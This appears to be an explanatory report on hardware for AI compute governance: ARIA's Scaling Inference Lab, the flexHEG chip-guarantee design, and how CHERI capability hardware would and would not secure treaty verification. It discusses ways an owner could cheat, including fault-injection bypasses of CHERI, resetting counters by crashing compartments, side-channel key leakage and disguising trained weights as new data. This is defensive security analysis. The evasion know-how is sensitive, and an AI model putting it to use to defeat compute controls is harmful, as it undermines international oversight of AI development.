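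The Scaling Inference Lab tests new hardware for inference, the running of trained AI models. It is part of Scaling Compute, a programme of nearly £100 million that ARIA launched in 2024 to find out whether new hardware could make large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper. The programme first funded 12 research projects on subjects such as unconventional processors and faster connections between chips, according to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026).

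A new component can perform well in laboratory tests but poorly in a full system, where memory, networking, power or cooling may limit its performance. The Lab puts one unproven technology into a complete rack of equipment, has real users run AI models on it, and compares the rack with commercial systems. It aims to build a new rack every six months.

ARIA's *Scaling Compute* names the partners for the first four:

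| Partner | What the rack tests |
|---|---|
| Quettaflop AI | Splitting a model into stages across cheaper or older GPUs, which pass results along like an assembly line |
| Callosum | Combining different types of accelerator and giving each suitable work |
| Oriole Networks | Very fast optical switches between chips |
| Lumai | Processors that calculate with light |

ARIA committed £50 million, starting with a £16 million grant to CommonAI, the company that runs the Lab (CommonAI, 2026). In December 2026 the Cabinet Office raised the government's additional contribution from £20 million to £25 million and reported that the Lab was already running real workloads on British hardware. Partners must match ARIA's support with money or technical work, which is closer to how Digital Security by Design operated.

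ARIA describes the Lab's goals in terms of cost and whole-system performance, and Scientific Computing World's *ARIA joins CommonAI to launch Scaling Inference Lab* adds efficiency and reliability. Security is not among the stated criteria. CommonAI's chairman, Andy Hopper, speaks of "trusted computing platforms", but neither he nor ARIA describes a test of resistance to attack.

The Lab has a link to secure hardware through its staff. ARIA chose CommonAI partly because its main contributors have experience of turning open research into widely used products, and ARIA cites OpenTitan, lowRISC's root of trust, as the example. That experience might be useful if the Lab ever tested a security chip in a working AI rack, but it is not doing so in any of the first four racks. The government's Secure Hardware Lab is part of a separate programme.

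## The AI chip guarantee design that ARIA commissioned

The three flexHEG reports that ARIA commissioned describe a proposed add-on for an AI accelerator. The add-on would let the chip's owner prove claims about how they have used the chip, and could also stop them from breaking rules they have agreed to.

James Petrie and Onni Aarne wrote the reports on the technology and on international agreements. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who have both worked on Safeguarded AI, wrote the overview with them. ARIA's commission produced a design and a research plan but no hardware.

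In Dalrymple's original concept, according to Petrie and colleagues, chips would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves. They would never report to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) still promised "automated compliance guarantees". By April 2025 the four had decided that early versions could not work this way. Everyone would have to believe that the software and the casing were almost flawless, which nobody could justify before the technology was widely used. Inspectors would have to examine some of the chips, so they would need a register of owners and locations.

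The final reports therefore give as much attention to a simpler use, in which the owner chooses to send signed claims and the hardware doesn't block any work.

### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor is a small computer, separate from the accelerator's own circuits, that checks whether the accelerator follows the agreed rules. Petrie and colleagues would ideally put it between the accelerator and everything outside, where it could read the data and instructions going in and out, along with some of the accelerator's internal state. It holds a private key and signs the results of its checks.

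The guarantee processor could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed limit by examining the detailed record of the run on the machine, so the record would not need to leave it. A stricter configuration could halt the run at the limit. It could also keep a finished model encrypted, so that the model would run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place.

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat some of the accelerator's work. They suggest making it as fast as one of the 192 cores in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which would let it recompute about 0.5% of the results, chosen at random. If a developer misdescribed 500 operations and couldn't predict which ones the processor would check, it would have about a 93% chance of catching at least one.

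The processor also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and enough memory for months of logs. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, and CHERI-Mocha is another candidate.

### The secure enclosure

The secure enclosure, not to be confused with a secure enclave, is a physical casing around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor.

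A tamper-evident enclosure could use seals, locks and cameras like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some older seals are breakable, but an owner would struggle to break thousands of them in one data centre without anyone noticing.

An enclosure that responds to tampering is harder to build. One design embeds a fine conductive mesh in the walls and constantly measures its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors watch for heat, radiation, lasers and disturbances in the supply voltage, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. When they detect an attack, the system erases the keys and can also destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do that:

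- **Capacitors** that discharge into critical circuits. Engineers could add these to existing accelerators.
- **Antifuses**, tiny switches that close permanently. Thousands or millions of them would be spread through the chip, so its maker would have to build them in.
- **A reactive material** on the chip's surface that burns out the circuits. This is the most experimental option.

Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit that triggers the response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

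The casing could also work as a physically unclonable function and generate the key from variations in its mesh. Damaging the mesh would destroy the key without need for a battery. But regenerating the key may take seconds, and some attacks could be faster, so this method might still need active sensors.

Heat and maintenance make this harder in a data centre. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the casing must let coolant or heat through without leaving a way in for an attacker. Parts also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. An operator who seals a whole rack can't easily replace a broken part. Spare accelerators inside the casing would help, but an attacker who opened a large casing would reach many chips at once.

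### The interlock and the network card

A guarantee processor that only monitors the accelerator from outside the data path can be fed false readings. In the interlock version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls or can read directly. The accelerator can then be a black box, so the verifier doesn't have to trust its internal design and its maker doesn't have to reveal much about it.

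The interlock can also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. The operator declares which accelerators will work together. Each guarantee processor then creates a session key and sends it only to the approved recipients, encrypted so that no other device can read it. An undeclared accelerator connected to the network would receive only data it could not decrypt. A company could use this to prove that a cluster has no more than a certain number of chips.

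The busier the connection, the more encryption it needs. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for NVIDIA's H100, as a share of the chip's computing power:

| Position of the interlock | Data per second | Cost of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | About 11% |
| On the fast links between nearby accelerators | 900 GB | About 3% |
| On the route to the wider network | 128 GB | About 0.5% |

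Dedicated encryption circuits might do the job more efficiently, but the wider network is the easiest place to start because the network card already sits there. Modern cards can read an accelerator's memory and encrypt data as it passes, and they contain programmable processors. They are also replaceable. Amazon puts its own network cards in NVIDIA's largest systems and already relies on such cards to isolate its cloud customers from one another. A company other than NVIDIA could therefore make a flexHEG card, which is why Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify.

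Some traffic between GPUs bypasses the network card, though. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over their own fast links, and only traffic leaving the rack goes through the cards. The guarantee processor could follow the work inside the rack by reading GPU memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings. Otherwise, the enclosure would have to surround the whole rack and the interlock would have to treat the rack as one very large accelerator, which would bring back the maintenance problem.

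### Counting the operations in a training run

Governments often use the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. A company could lie about this number by declaring that 80% of a data centre is answering users' questions and 20% is training a model, when all of it is training one model.

Counting operations is difficult because accelerators constantly pass results to each other. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two have performed only 3,000 operations.

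Petrie and Aarne avoid double counting by having each interlock keep a separate entry for every accelerator that could have influenced its data:

1. The operator switches the accelerators off for long enough to clear their memory. Each interlock then starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. A performs 2,000 operations. It sends B the result with its log attached: A 2,000.
3. B copies that entry and performs 1,000 operations. Its log is now A 2,000, B 1,000.
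4. B sends its result back. A already has its own entry, so it adds only B's. The total is 3,000.
5. A performs another 500 operations and sends the result to C, which has already performed 400. C's log is A 2,500, B 1,000, C 400, for a total of 3,900.
6. An older message from B reaches C with the entry A 2,000. C keeps the higher figure, 2,500.

The same method works for a large run. Suppose 20,000 accelerators each perform 2 × 10²¹ operations, and the agreed limit is 10²⁶. The logs add up to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company can export the model with a certificate that it took fewer than 10²⁶. If the run lasted three times as long, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the company couldn't get the certificate. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for this cluster would be about 560 kilobytes. For a million accelerators it would be roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with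 the gigabytes the accelerators normally exchange.

An accelerator might keep computing while it sends a result, after the interlock has sent the log. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for these operations in advance and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it.

Data from outside is a bigger loophole, because a developer could train a model up to the limit, then bring the result back in disguised as training data for a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne propose two defences. An auditor could inspect the data and publish its fingerprint, which the interlock would compare with the data that came in. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose fingerprint someone had recorded months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. Small amounts of unexplained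 data could enter freely, but the interlock would log them so that they couldn't add up unnoticed.

The method depends on each interlock having an accurate count for its accelerator. The count could come from the chip's internal counters, the programs sent to the chip or its power use, but the owner may be able to falsify some of these sources. Random recomputation would make falsification harder, but it requires the developer's software to describe every operation in a standard form. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating the language and checks for this would take about 20 person-years.

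A certificate for one model also doesn't show that the company has no other model. To address this, Petrie and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which the company accounts for everything its chips did, including idle time, and shows that the total matches the data centre's full capacity. If any capacity is unaccounted for, the verifier has reason to investigate.

Even accurate accounts would leave some room for evasion. A developer could train several models, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system that sends each question to the most suitable one. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single model of the same total size, and they would set limits low enough to compensate for this kind of evasion.

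### Who can change the rules

An ordinary device needs only its manufacturer's signature on new firmware, but a flexHEG could require signatures from several parties (*k* out of *n*). The processor checks the signatures against a list of approved keys, ignores duplicates and installs the update only if enough valid signatures remain. An update can itself change the list or the number of signatures required.

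The choice of threshold is political. With five states and a threshold of four, any four could pass a rule that slows down the kind of chip the fifth relies on. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Their basic scheme has three parts:

- All of a small group of major states or blocs must sign any change to the rules.
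- Each version of the firmware expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip locks if the owner hasn't installed a newer version or an extension.
- A majority of the group can extend the current version if its members can't agree on a new one.

Expiry is needed because the owner controls what reaches the chip, and so could block an order to stop but couldn't forge a signed permission to continue. Extensions are needed because otherwise any member could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. But members could agree to stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest making each chip prove which version it runs, though a state could claim that its hidden chips had been lost.

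In *flexHEG*, a talk to AI security researchers, Dalrymple (2025) proposed much faster changes, with chips able to receive new rules about every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. The updates could arrive over a one-way link, so a chip would not need a channel for sending data out.

If the states only want to verify each other's claims, they can avoid most of this. Owners can then install updates when they like, and each signed claim identifies the rules it refers to. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one that chips enforce. If one side broke it, the other could respond immediately, whereas a state bound by enforced rules would first have to find a way to remove them from its own chips.

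They support this with a simple model of two rival states. Each state values the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at *W*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise the first to break the agreement wins with probability *q*. Breaking it is worthwhile only if

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, a state would need a 74% chance of winning before it was tempted. Quick detection could keep the chance below that. But if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement (*W* = 2), the threshold falls to 56%, and even a small head start might be enough. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on *W*, which is a guess about how much governments value winning.

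### Why the design has to be open

Publishing the design lets a suspicious government's experts look for a hidden surveillance channel or off switch, but they might still miss a subtle, deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards in this way. They recommend that rival states review the design together and ask for a reason for every choice.

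This matters most for the enclosure. Engineers can prove properties of a processor's logic, but they have no equivalent method for an enclosure. Makers of secure enclosures also tend to keep their methods secret, which wouldn't work here because the most likely attackers are the participating states. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the enclosure may need a completely new design that the states develop together.

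If the states can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would act only when the two agreed. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

A trustworthy design also gives no protection if the factory builds something else. Inspectors would watch production, test the processors independently and send them to customers at random. They would also take apart about one finished device in a thousand. That would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device if someone had slipped 1,000 into production, but only about 10% if there were 100. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against cheating on a large training run, which would take many compromised chips, but a weaker one against stealing a model, which might take only one.

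### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes, which mostly trade security against speed:

| Route | How it works | Main weakness | Who has to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Existing security features on the CPU and GPU sign a record of the programs and data | A developer can run other software, and the hardware isn't built to resist a determined owner | Few others, so it is the quickest |
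| Firmware | New code on processors already inside the accelerator | Relies on existing, mostly proprietary hardware | The maker of each component, which must sign the code |
| Retrofitted hardware | A new network card or plug-in device, with an enclosure added later | Easier to separate from the accelerator | Data-centre operators, and preferably chip makers |
| Built-in hardware | A guarantee processor on the accelerator's circuit board or on the chip itself | Slow, and can't protect chips already in use | The accelerator's designer |

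The estimate for built-in hardware is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. Adding the feature to all the leading accelerators might take one to four years. The older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too slow for the most advanced AI work, based on past generations of NVIDIA chips. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the one-to-four-year figure is a rough guess because NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules.

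They estimate that retrofitted hardware or firmware would take two to four years if it is easy to integrate. They outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million to develop an enclosure, a guarantee processor for a network card, a reliable record of operations and automatic checks of the rules. Their estimates for the individual tasks add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts into a working system.

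### The 2027 aim and the prototypes

The reports aim for deployment at scale by 2027. Companies planned to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030, and Petrie and Aarne thought AI developers might still be using the equipment in them when the most dangerous systems arrived.

Built-in hardware can no longer meet that date. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when the reports came out, the older chips would have gone out of use for advanced AI work between the end of 2028 and early 2033. If it started in December 2026, this would happen between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

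A complete retrofitted system by 2027 also looks very unlikely. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an IFP essay written after the reports, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then turn it into a product. Even if that programme had begun immediately after the reports, it would not have finished until 2028. ARIA is currently offering £2–3 million for one centre to research physical roots of trust, which is well below the cost of even the cheapest version of Petrie and Aarne's project.

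Software, perhaps with some firmware changes, is the only route that could plausibly be in wide use by the end of 2027, but it is the least secure against a state that owns the chips. When the reports appeared, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already developing software that uses security keys in the processors to sign a record of how a model was trained. In April 2025, NVIDIA's version of the underlying feature worked only within a single server, so it couldn't yet cover a large training run.

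Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, a device that measures an accelerator's power use in detail, which could help reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. But the device measures the accelerator from outside and doesn't control the flow of data, so it tests only a small part of the design.

### Whether the casing can withstand a state

To argue that a secure flexHEG is possible, Dalrymple divides the task into six smaller problems: sensors around the chip, noise to mask signals that leak out, a way to disable the chip, a processor to check the rules, a channel for authenticated updates, and encrypted links between chips. He says not all of these are completely solved.

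He is most confident about software. He thinks a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017 showed that engineers can use mathematical proof to write programs with no exploitable bugs, and he expects AI to make this much cheaper. He calls protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks "less clearly possible", but argues from physics that anything leaving a chip has to cross the surface around it, so engineers should be able to list all the ways information could escape and block each one.

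That is a reason to think no law of physics rules out a secure enclosure, but it is much weaker evidence that engineers can build one around a hot chip with cooling pipes through the walls. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and they don't know how much doing so would cost per device.

They reply that the enclosure doesn't have to be perfect if cheating is expensive and likely to be discovered. To cheat secretly, a state would have to open thousands of casings without leaving a trace, despite random inspections, foreign spies and possible whistleblowers. This is a good answer for agreements that only verify past use. It is less convincing for enforced rules, because a state that has openly abandoned the agreement could assign thousands of experts to remove the restrictions.

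### Cost, abuse and dependence on chip makers

Petrie and Aarne suggest that data-centre operators might tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if leaders strongly supported the plan. For the four million H100s that Baker and colleagues priced at $120 billion, 5% would be $6 billion. The actual cost of a flexHEG will be uncertain until someone builds an enclosure that handles the heat and allows repairs.

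A more serious objection is that whoever controls the updates could abuse that control. A government that could deny chips permission to run would have enormous power over companies and other countries. Aarne and Petrie would restrict the technology to specialised AI chips and require several states to approve any rule. They also propose a permanent minimum of permitted use, such as letting small clusters always run anything, but think it would be hard to include in early versions because nobody could force owners to fix its flaws. They argue that governments convinced that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons will impose controls anyway, and that a flexHEG could make those controls more private and more open to scrutiny.

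That last argument is only a comparison with other kinds of control, and it doesn't remove the danger. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad case in which one state secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips, then uses its veto to stop everyone else from changing theirs. They accept that even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to important states. This is another reason to begin with verification, which gives governments no new way to switch off a chip.

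The design's reliance on chip makers may be its biggest practical obstacle. Only manufacturers can sign new firmware for their processors or build a guarantee processor into an accelerator, and Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that companies will develop the technology in time on their own. The replaceable network card would partly address this by letting another company do most of the work, but data-centre operators would still have to install it, and many have invested in their own network hardware and encryption. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could create demand by requiring tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy, or in chips exported to countries they don't fully trust.

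## What capability hardware would and would not secure in an AI verification system

A flexHEG needs a small processor whose firmware attackers can't take over. CHERI makes firmware harder to take over, but nobody seems to have proposed using it in a flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne name OpenTitan, Caliptra and a security chip called TROPIC01 as open designs that could serve as the guarantee processor, but they don't appear to consider CHERI. *Cerisier* (2026) presents a method for proving properties of attestation on capability machines in general. The analysis below is therefore original and untested. It assumes a guarantee processor with a CHERI core, running firmware divided into compartments.

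Petrie and Aarne list six ways to attack a flexHEG, starting with firmware flaws such as buffer overflows, which CHERI directly addresses. CHERI has little effect on most of the other five, which are loopholes in the rules, physical tampering, backdoors added during design or manufacture, secret changes to the cluster, and attacks on the systems that authorise devices.

### From the count to the inspector

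Suppose a company with 20,000 accelerators has agreed to keep every training run below 10²⁶ operations. It sends a foreign inspector a signed certificate that its latest run stayed under the limit.

| Step | CHERI prevents | CHERI only contains | CHERI leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerator reports its operations | Memory errors in the accelerator's firmware, if the processors running it also have CHERI | Malicious code in one part of that firmware | A false count from the owner's software or altered wiring |
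| The guarantee processor reads logs from other chips | An overlong log overwriting memory | A hijacked log reader, which can still invent entries | A well-formed log with false numbers |
| It adds up the entries | Reads and writes outside the log | Malicious code in other compartments | Mistakes in the arithmetic |
| It compares the total with the limit | A stray pointer changing the stored limit | A crash in the checking code | A badly written rule |
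| It signs the certificate | Other code reading the key by mistake | A hijacked compartment that can request signatures but can't read the key | Physical theft of the key, or a copy made at the factory |
| The inspector checks the signature | Memory errors in the inspector's software, if it runs on CHERI | A hijacked program on the inspector's machine | Missing certificates, false keys and undeclared chips |

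CHERI helps most at the second step, because the guarantee processor has to read data from machines that the owner controls. If another chip sends an overlong log and the firmware doesn't check its length, the extra bytes could overwrite the count on a conventional processor, whereas a CHERI processor blocks the write and raises an exception.

But the trap creates a new problem, because CHERIoT recovers from a crash by resetting the compartment's variables. If the count is one of them, the owner could deliberately crash the firmware to set it back to zero while the half-trained model stays in the accelerator's memory. The developers should therefore keep the count in a different compartment from the code that reads logs. If the counting compartment itself restarts, the system should end the session and clear the accelerator's memory before starting another. Petrie and Aarne already require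 a power cycle at the start of each session, so this would extend their rule to crashes.

The third step shows how a simple mistake can get past CHERI. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes for each accelerator's count of operations, which is ample. If a programmer used an ordinary 64-bit number instead, the count would return to zero after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it would reach that limit in roughly two and a half hours. CHERI would not trap the error, because no pointer goes out of bounds. A mathematical proof about the counting code could rule it out.

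The signing compartment should accept totals only from the counting compartment. CHERI can enforce this, and an inspector could confirm it from CHERIoT's linker report. However, an attacker who controls the counting compartment can get a valid signature on a false total without seeing the key, so the counting code needs as much scrutiny as the code that handles the key.

### Physical faults

An attacker with physical access to a chip can cause errors by disturbing its supply voltage or clock, or by using a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. CHERI's designers exclude such attacks from their threat model. *Arm Morello Programme* (Watson, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) states that Morello is not expected to resist power glitching or Rowhammer, a technique in which software disturbs neighbouring memory cells.

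In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) tested what such faults could do, using a modified emulator of a CHERI processor running CheriBSD. The work is a master's thesis from KTH in Stockholm, written at Ericsson and submitted in July 2026. Schreyer simulated two kinds of fault. In one, a stored bit changes in a capability, its tag or the record of freed memory. In the other, the processor carries out a memory operation but skips CHERI's check.

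All four types of attack in the study succeeded:

| Result of the attack | Fewest faults needed |
|---|---|
| Writing past the end of a buffer | 1 |
| Taking control of which code runs next | 1 or 2, depending on the method |
| Changing important data while the program runs normally | 1 |
| Using freed memory after the program has reallocated it | 1 |

These numbers are minimums. The emulator put every fault in exactly the right place at the right moment, whereas a real disturbance may miss its target or damage neighbouring bits. Schreyer could also inspect the memory layout of the running program. The study didn't use a physical chip or test whether compartments would have limited the damage.

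CHERI still made the attacks harder, because the same bugs can be exploited on an ordinary processor without a fault. A more elaborate attack that changes many values in sequence failed. Schreyer found that even on a 32-bit CHERI system, the attack would need at least eight faults just to restore the tags on its pointers.

Causing a single fault is hard for someone attacking over the internet, but easier for a state that owns thousands of identical devices and can practise on them. Faults also happen by accident. Schreyer cites a Mozilla engineer's report that about 25,000 of 470,000 crash reports in one week may have come from accidental bit flips. An inspector who saw a few unexplained errors in a large cluster therefore couldn't assume that the owner had caused them.

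A guarantee processor would therefore need other protection alongside CHERI. Schreyer suggests error-correcting memory for tags and for the record of freed memory, a cryptographic code to reveal changes to a capability, and duplicate checks. The lockstep cores that lowRISC plans for CHERI-Mocha should reveal when only one of them skips a check, but if both read the same corrupted capability from memory, they will produce the same wrong result. Lockstep and error correction deal with different faults, so the device needs both, as well as a casing that makes it difficult to cause faults.

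### Side channels and speculative execution

When a fast processor wrongly predicts what a program will do next, it discards the work it did on that prediction but may leave traces, such as changes to which data is in the cache. Spectre-type attacks infer secrets from these traces. Morello's designers also left defence against these attacks out of its goals.

The processor's wrong guesses create two separate problems for CHERI. Hostile code may use them to read outside its compartment, and trusted code, such as the signing code, may leak a key that it is entitled to use. Programmers normally protect keys by writing "constant-time" code, whose timing and pattern of memory accesses don't depend on the secret. Wrong guesses can undo this protection because the processor may briefly run instructions that the programmer never meant to apply to the key.

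*SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) examines two earlier solutions. The Capability Speculation Contract requires the processor to stay within a program's capabilities even during speculative execution, when it runs instructions based on a guess. This stops hostile code from reading outside its compartment, but the key can still leak through the signing code, which legitimately holds a capability for it. The second solution, BLACKOUT, marks secret data and stops it from affecting the processor's timing. *SCHERI* presents two working attacks on the BLACKOUT prototype, which succeeded because an ordinary pointer to the stack could still reach secret data after a wrong guess, and the processor then treated that data as public.

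SCHERI reverses the default by treating data on the stack as secret unless the processor has marked it as public. Song and colleagues proved in a mathematical model that a program that is constant-time when the processor does not guess ahead stays constant-time when it does. This is a strong result, but chip makers would still have to build the design and show that the circuit matches the model. The proof also does not cover attacks that measure power use or electromagnetic signals, or that deliberately cause faults, all of which an owner could try.

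It would be simpler to keep the signing key on a small core without speculative execution. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat some of the accelerator's calculations, which favours a more complex design. But the fast part of the processor could repeat the calculations and pass the results to the small core, without ever needing the key. The signing circuits would still have to mask their power use, and the casing would have to keep measuring equipment away from them.

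### Hidden changes to the silicon

A state could also change the chip before anyone installs it. Even a small change to the circuit that handles tags could let a program create valid capabilities from plain numbers. The firmware and its linker report would still look correct.

The proof by Ploix and colleagues covers the CHERIoT-Ibex circuit design, but it can't show that a factory built that design. CHERIoT's extra circuitry also gives inspectors slightly more to check.

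Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to gain confidence in the finished hardware:

- **Scans:** Inspectors compare images of randomly chosen chips with the published design. Petrie and Aarne don't report a test of how reliably this would reveal a small change.
- **FPGAs:** These have a regular structure, which may make odd changes easier to spot. Inspectors can also load different versions of the same design, so a saboteur can't predict which part of the chip will do which job.
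- **Several suppliers:** Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers run the same instructions, and the device acts on the majority result.

An open CHERI core could suit the last two. Sonata already runs one on an FPGA, and several factories could make chips from the same verified design. A factory's secret change would then affect only its own chips, but a flaw in the shared design would affect all of them. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using more suppliers increases the risk that one compromised processor could sabotage the accelerator.

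These methods are weakest against a flaw that a state puts into the design. Petrie and Aarne worry most about complicated parts that are hard to check by formal proof. For example, a participating state might steer the others towards an enclosure with a weakness that only its laboratories know about. Open publication gives other states a chance to find the weakness but doesn't guarantee that they will.

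### Who holds the signing keys

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it. On NVIDIA's H100, the manufacturer fuses keys into the GPU, according to a RAND report cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A foreign inspector therefore has to trust NVIDIA to have made the keys properly and kept no copies. Anyone with a copy can use an ordinary computer to sign a certificate for a training run that never took place, and CHERI on the real chip can't prevent this.

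A physically unclonable function would let each device create its own key, so the factory wouldn't have to supply one. But the key still passes through the chip's wiring and registers when the device uses it, and Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with laboratory equipment might read it there. They suggest arranging the casing so that nobody can reach those parts without destroying the function that creates the key.

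The inspector also needs a reliable list of genuine devices' public keys. Manufacturers usually supply such lists, but for an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that others can compare them. This would expose a false key that only one party had added, but not one that the parties had colluded to add.

The keys that authorise firmware updates need similar care. CHERI can keep the update code away from the signing key and the count, but a CHERI processor will still run a bad update that carries enough valid signatures. The rule on how many states must sign is therefore as important to security as the processor.

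### When the owner is the attacker

CHERI was built to protect a device's owner from outsiders who exploit bugs in its software. Treaty verification requires a device that also resists tampering by its owner, who controls the building, the power supply and the staff. If the device accepts the owner's firmware, the owner doesn't need a bug to exploit. CHERI enforces whatever division of authority the first firmware sets up, so someone other than the owner must sign that firmware.

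How much CHERI helps depends on who is likely to attack. Petrie and Aarne describe four situations:

| Use of the flexHEG | Likely attacker | Value of CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a company's models | Outside hackers or a rogue employee | High, because many attacks come through software |
| Domestic regulation | A company cheating in secret with a few trusted staff | Fairly high, because the company has to avoid obvious tampering |
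| Verifying a treaty | A state cheating in secret, perhaps with hundreds of specialists | Useful, but only with strong physical protection |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that has openly broken it, perhaps with thousands of specialists | Limited, because the state can take the hardware apart |

The ratings in the last column are estimates based on the preceding analysis, not test results.

The best argument for CHERI in a treaty is that software attacks scale easily. Once a state finds a software flaw, it can use the same attack on all 20,000 accelerators without opening their casings, and inspectors may find no trace. A physical attack usually has to be repeated on each device and may leave marks. Petrie and Aarne expect companies evading domestic rules to look for firmware flaws because they could deny knowing about them. By blocking many of these flaws, CHERI would push a cheating state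 towards methods that inspectors are more likely to discover.

Metzger and colleagues expect attackers to turn to supply-chain attacks and other kinds of bugs once CHERI blocks memory errors. CHERI would add less protection if the developers wrote all the guarantee processor's firmware in Rust or proved it memory-safe.

Petrie and Aarne compare their standard to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say never achieved perfect verification but made secret violations more costly. By that standard, CHERI can be useful even if a state sometimes compromises a device.

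### What today's AI chips already offer

Some AI chips already provide confidential computing, which runs a program in an encrypted, isolated environment and uses attestation to show what is running there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes NVIDIA's H100 as the most relevant example because the protected environment includes the accelerator. Intel's closest equivalent, TDX, can isolate a whole virtual machine, but its attestation mainly covers the CPU.

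Confidential computing uses attestation to show an inspector which program a device loaded, while CHERI makes it harder for an attacker to take over that program later. A guarantee processor would need both. Morello couldn't show how they work together in a fast Arm chip, because the processor it was based on lacked Arm's Realm Management Extension, which supports confidential computing.

Confidential computing comes closer to what a treaty needs in one respect, because it is meant to protect a cloud customer from the company that runs the servers. But that customer wants an honest report, whereas under a treaty one organisation may own the servers, write the training program and want a false report. That organisation can choose which programs to run in the protected environment and do the rest of its training elsewhere.

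Existing products also have practical limits. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop on AI verification from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, says their defences against sophisticated physical attacks are typically limited, and that current versions are usually unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise concludes that using the technology on AI accelerators for governance still requires research and development.

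Confidential computing is still more useful than CHERI for a company that wants to reassure a customer or a domestic regulator, because it runs on chips that AI companies already own. No AI accelerator on sale has CHERI.

### What the 2026 workshop judged ready

FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the workshop on 17 May 2026 for more than 100 researchers and engineers. The most promising near-term use was showing which version of a model is running, which would let a customer check that a company is using the same model that outside experts tested. FAR.AI wrote in its summary that this is technically feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype.

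Evidence about training was less advanced:

| Method | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Available on some chips, with the limits described above |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its data | Historically far too slow, but real-time proofs for the largest models looked plausible in the coming years |
| Repeating a sample of a model's answers | A prototype had overcome the problem that the same input can give slightly different results |
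| Measuring power use from outside the chip | Early work on identifying broad types of computation |
| Showing how much computation a training run used | A direction for future research |

The company's claim to its inspector belongs in the last row. Researchers at the workshop discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to cover that claim, but had no system ready for a large cluster.

The summary also says that reports from trusted hardware inside a hostile state's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own. In some ways, outside measurements are harder for the owner to manipulate. If the guarantee processor reported that most of the accelerators had been idle while the building drew nearly full power, the inspector would have reason to investigate. Power readings are too coarse to replace an exact count, but they could expose a large lie.

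Another proposal, from Mauricio Baker of RAND, would avoid replacing data-centre hardware. An inspector would send a machine challenges to verify what its memory contains, or that the memory has been erased, and use the responses to work out what the machine could be doing.

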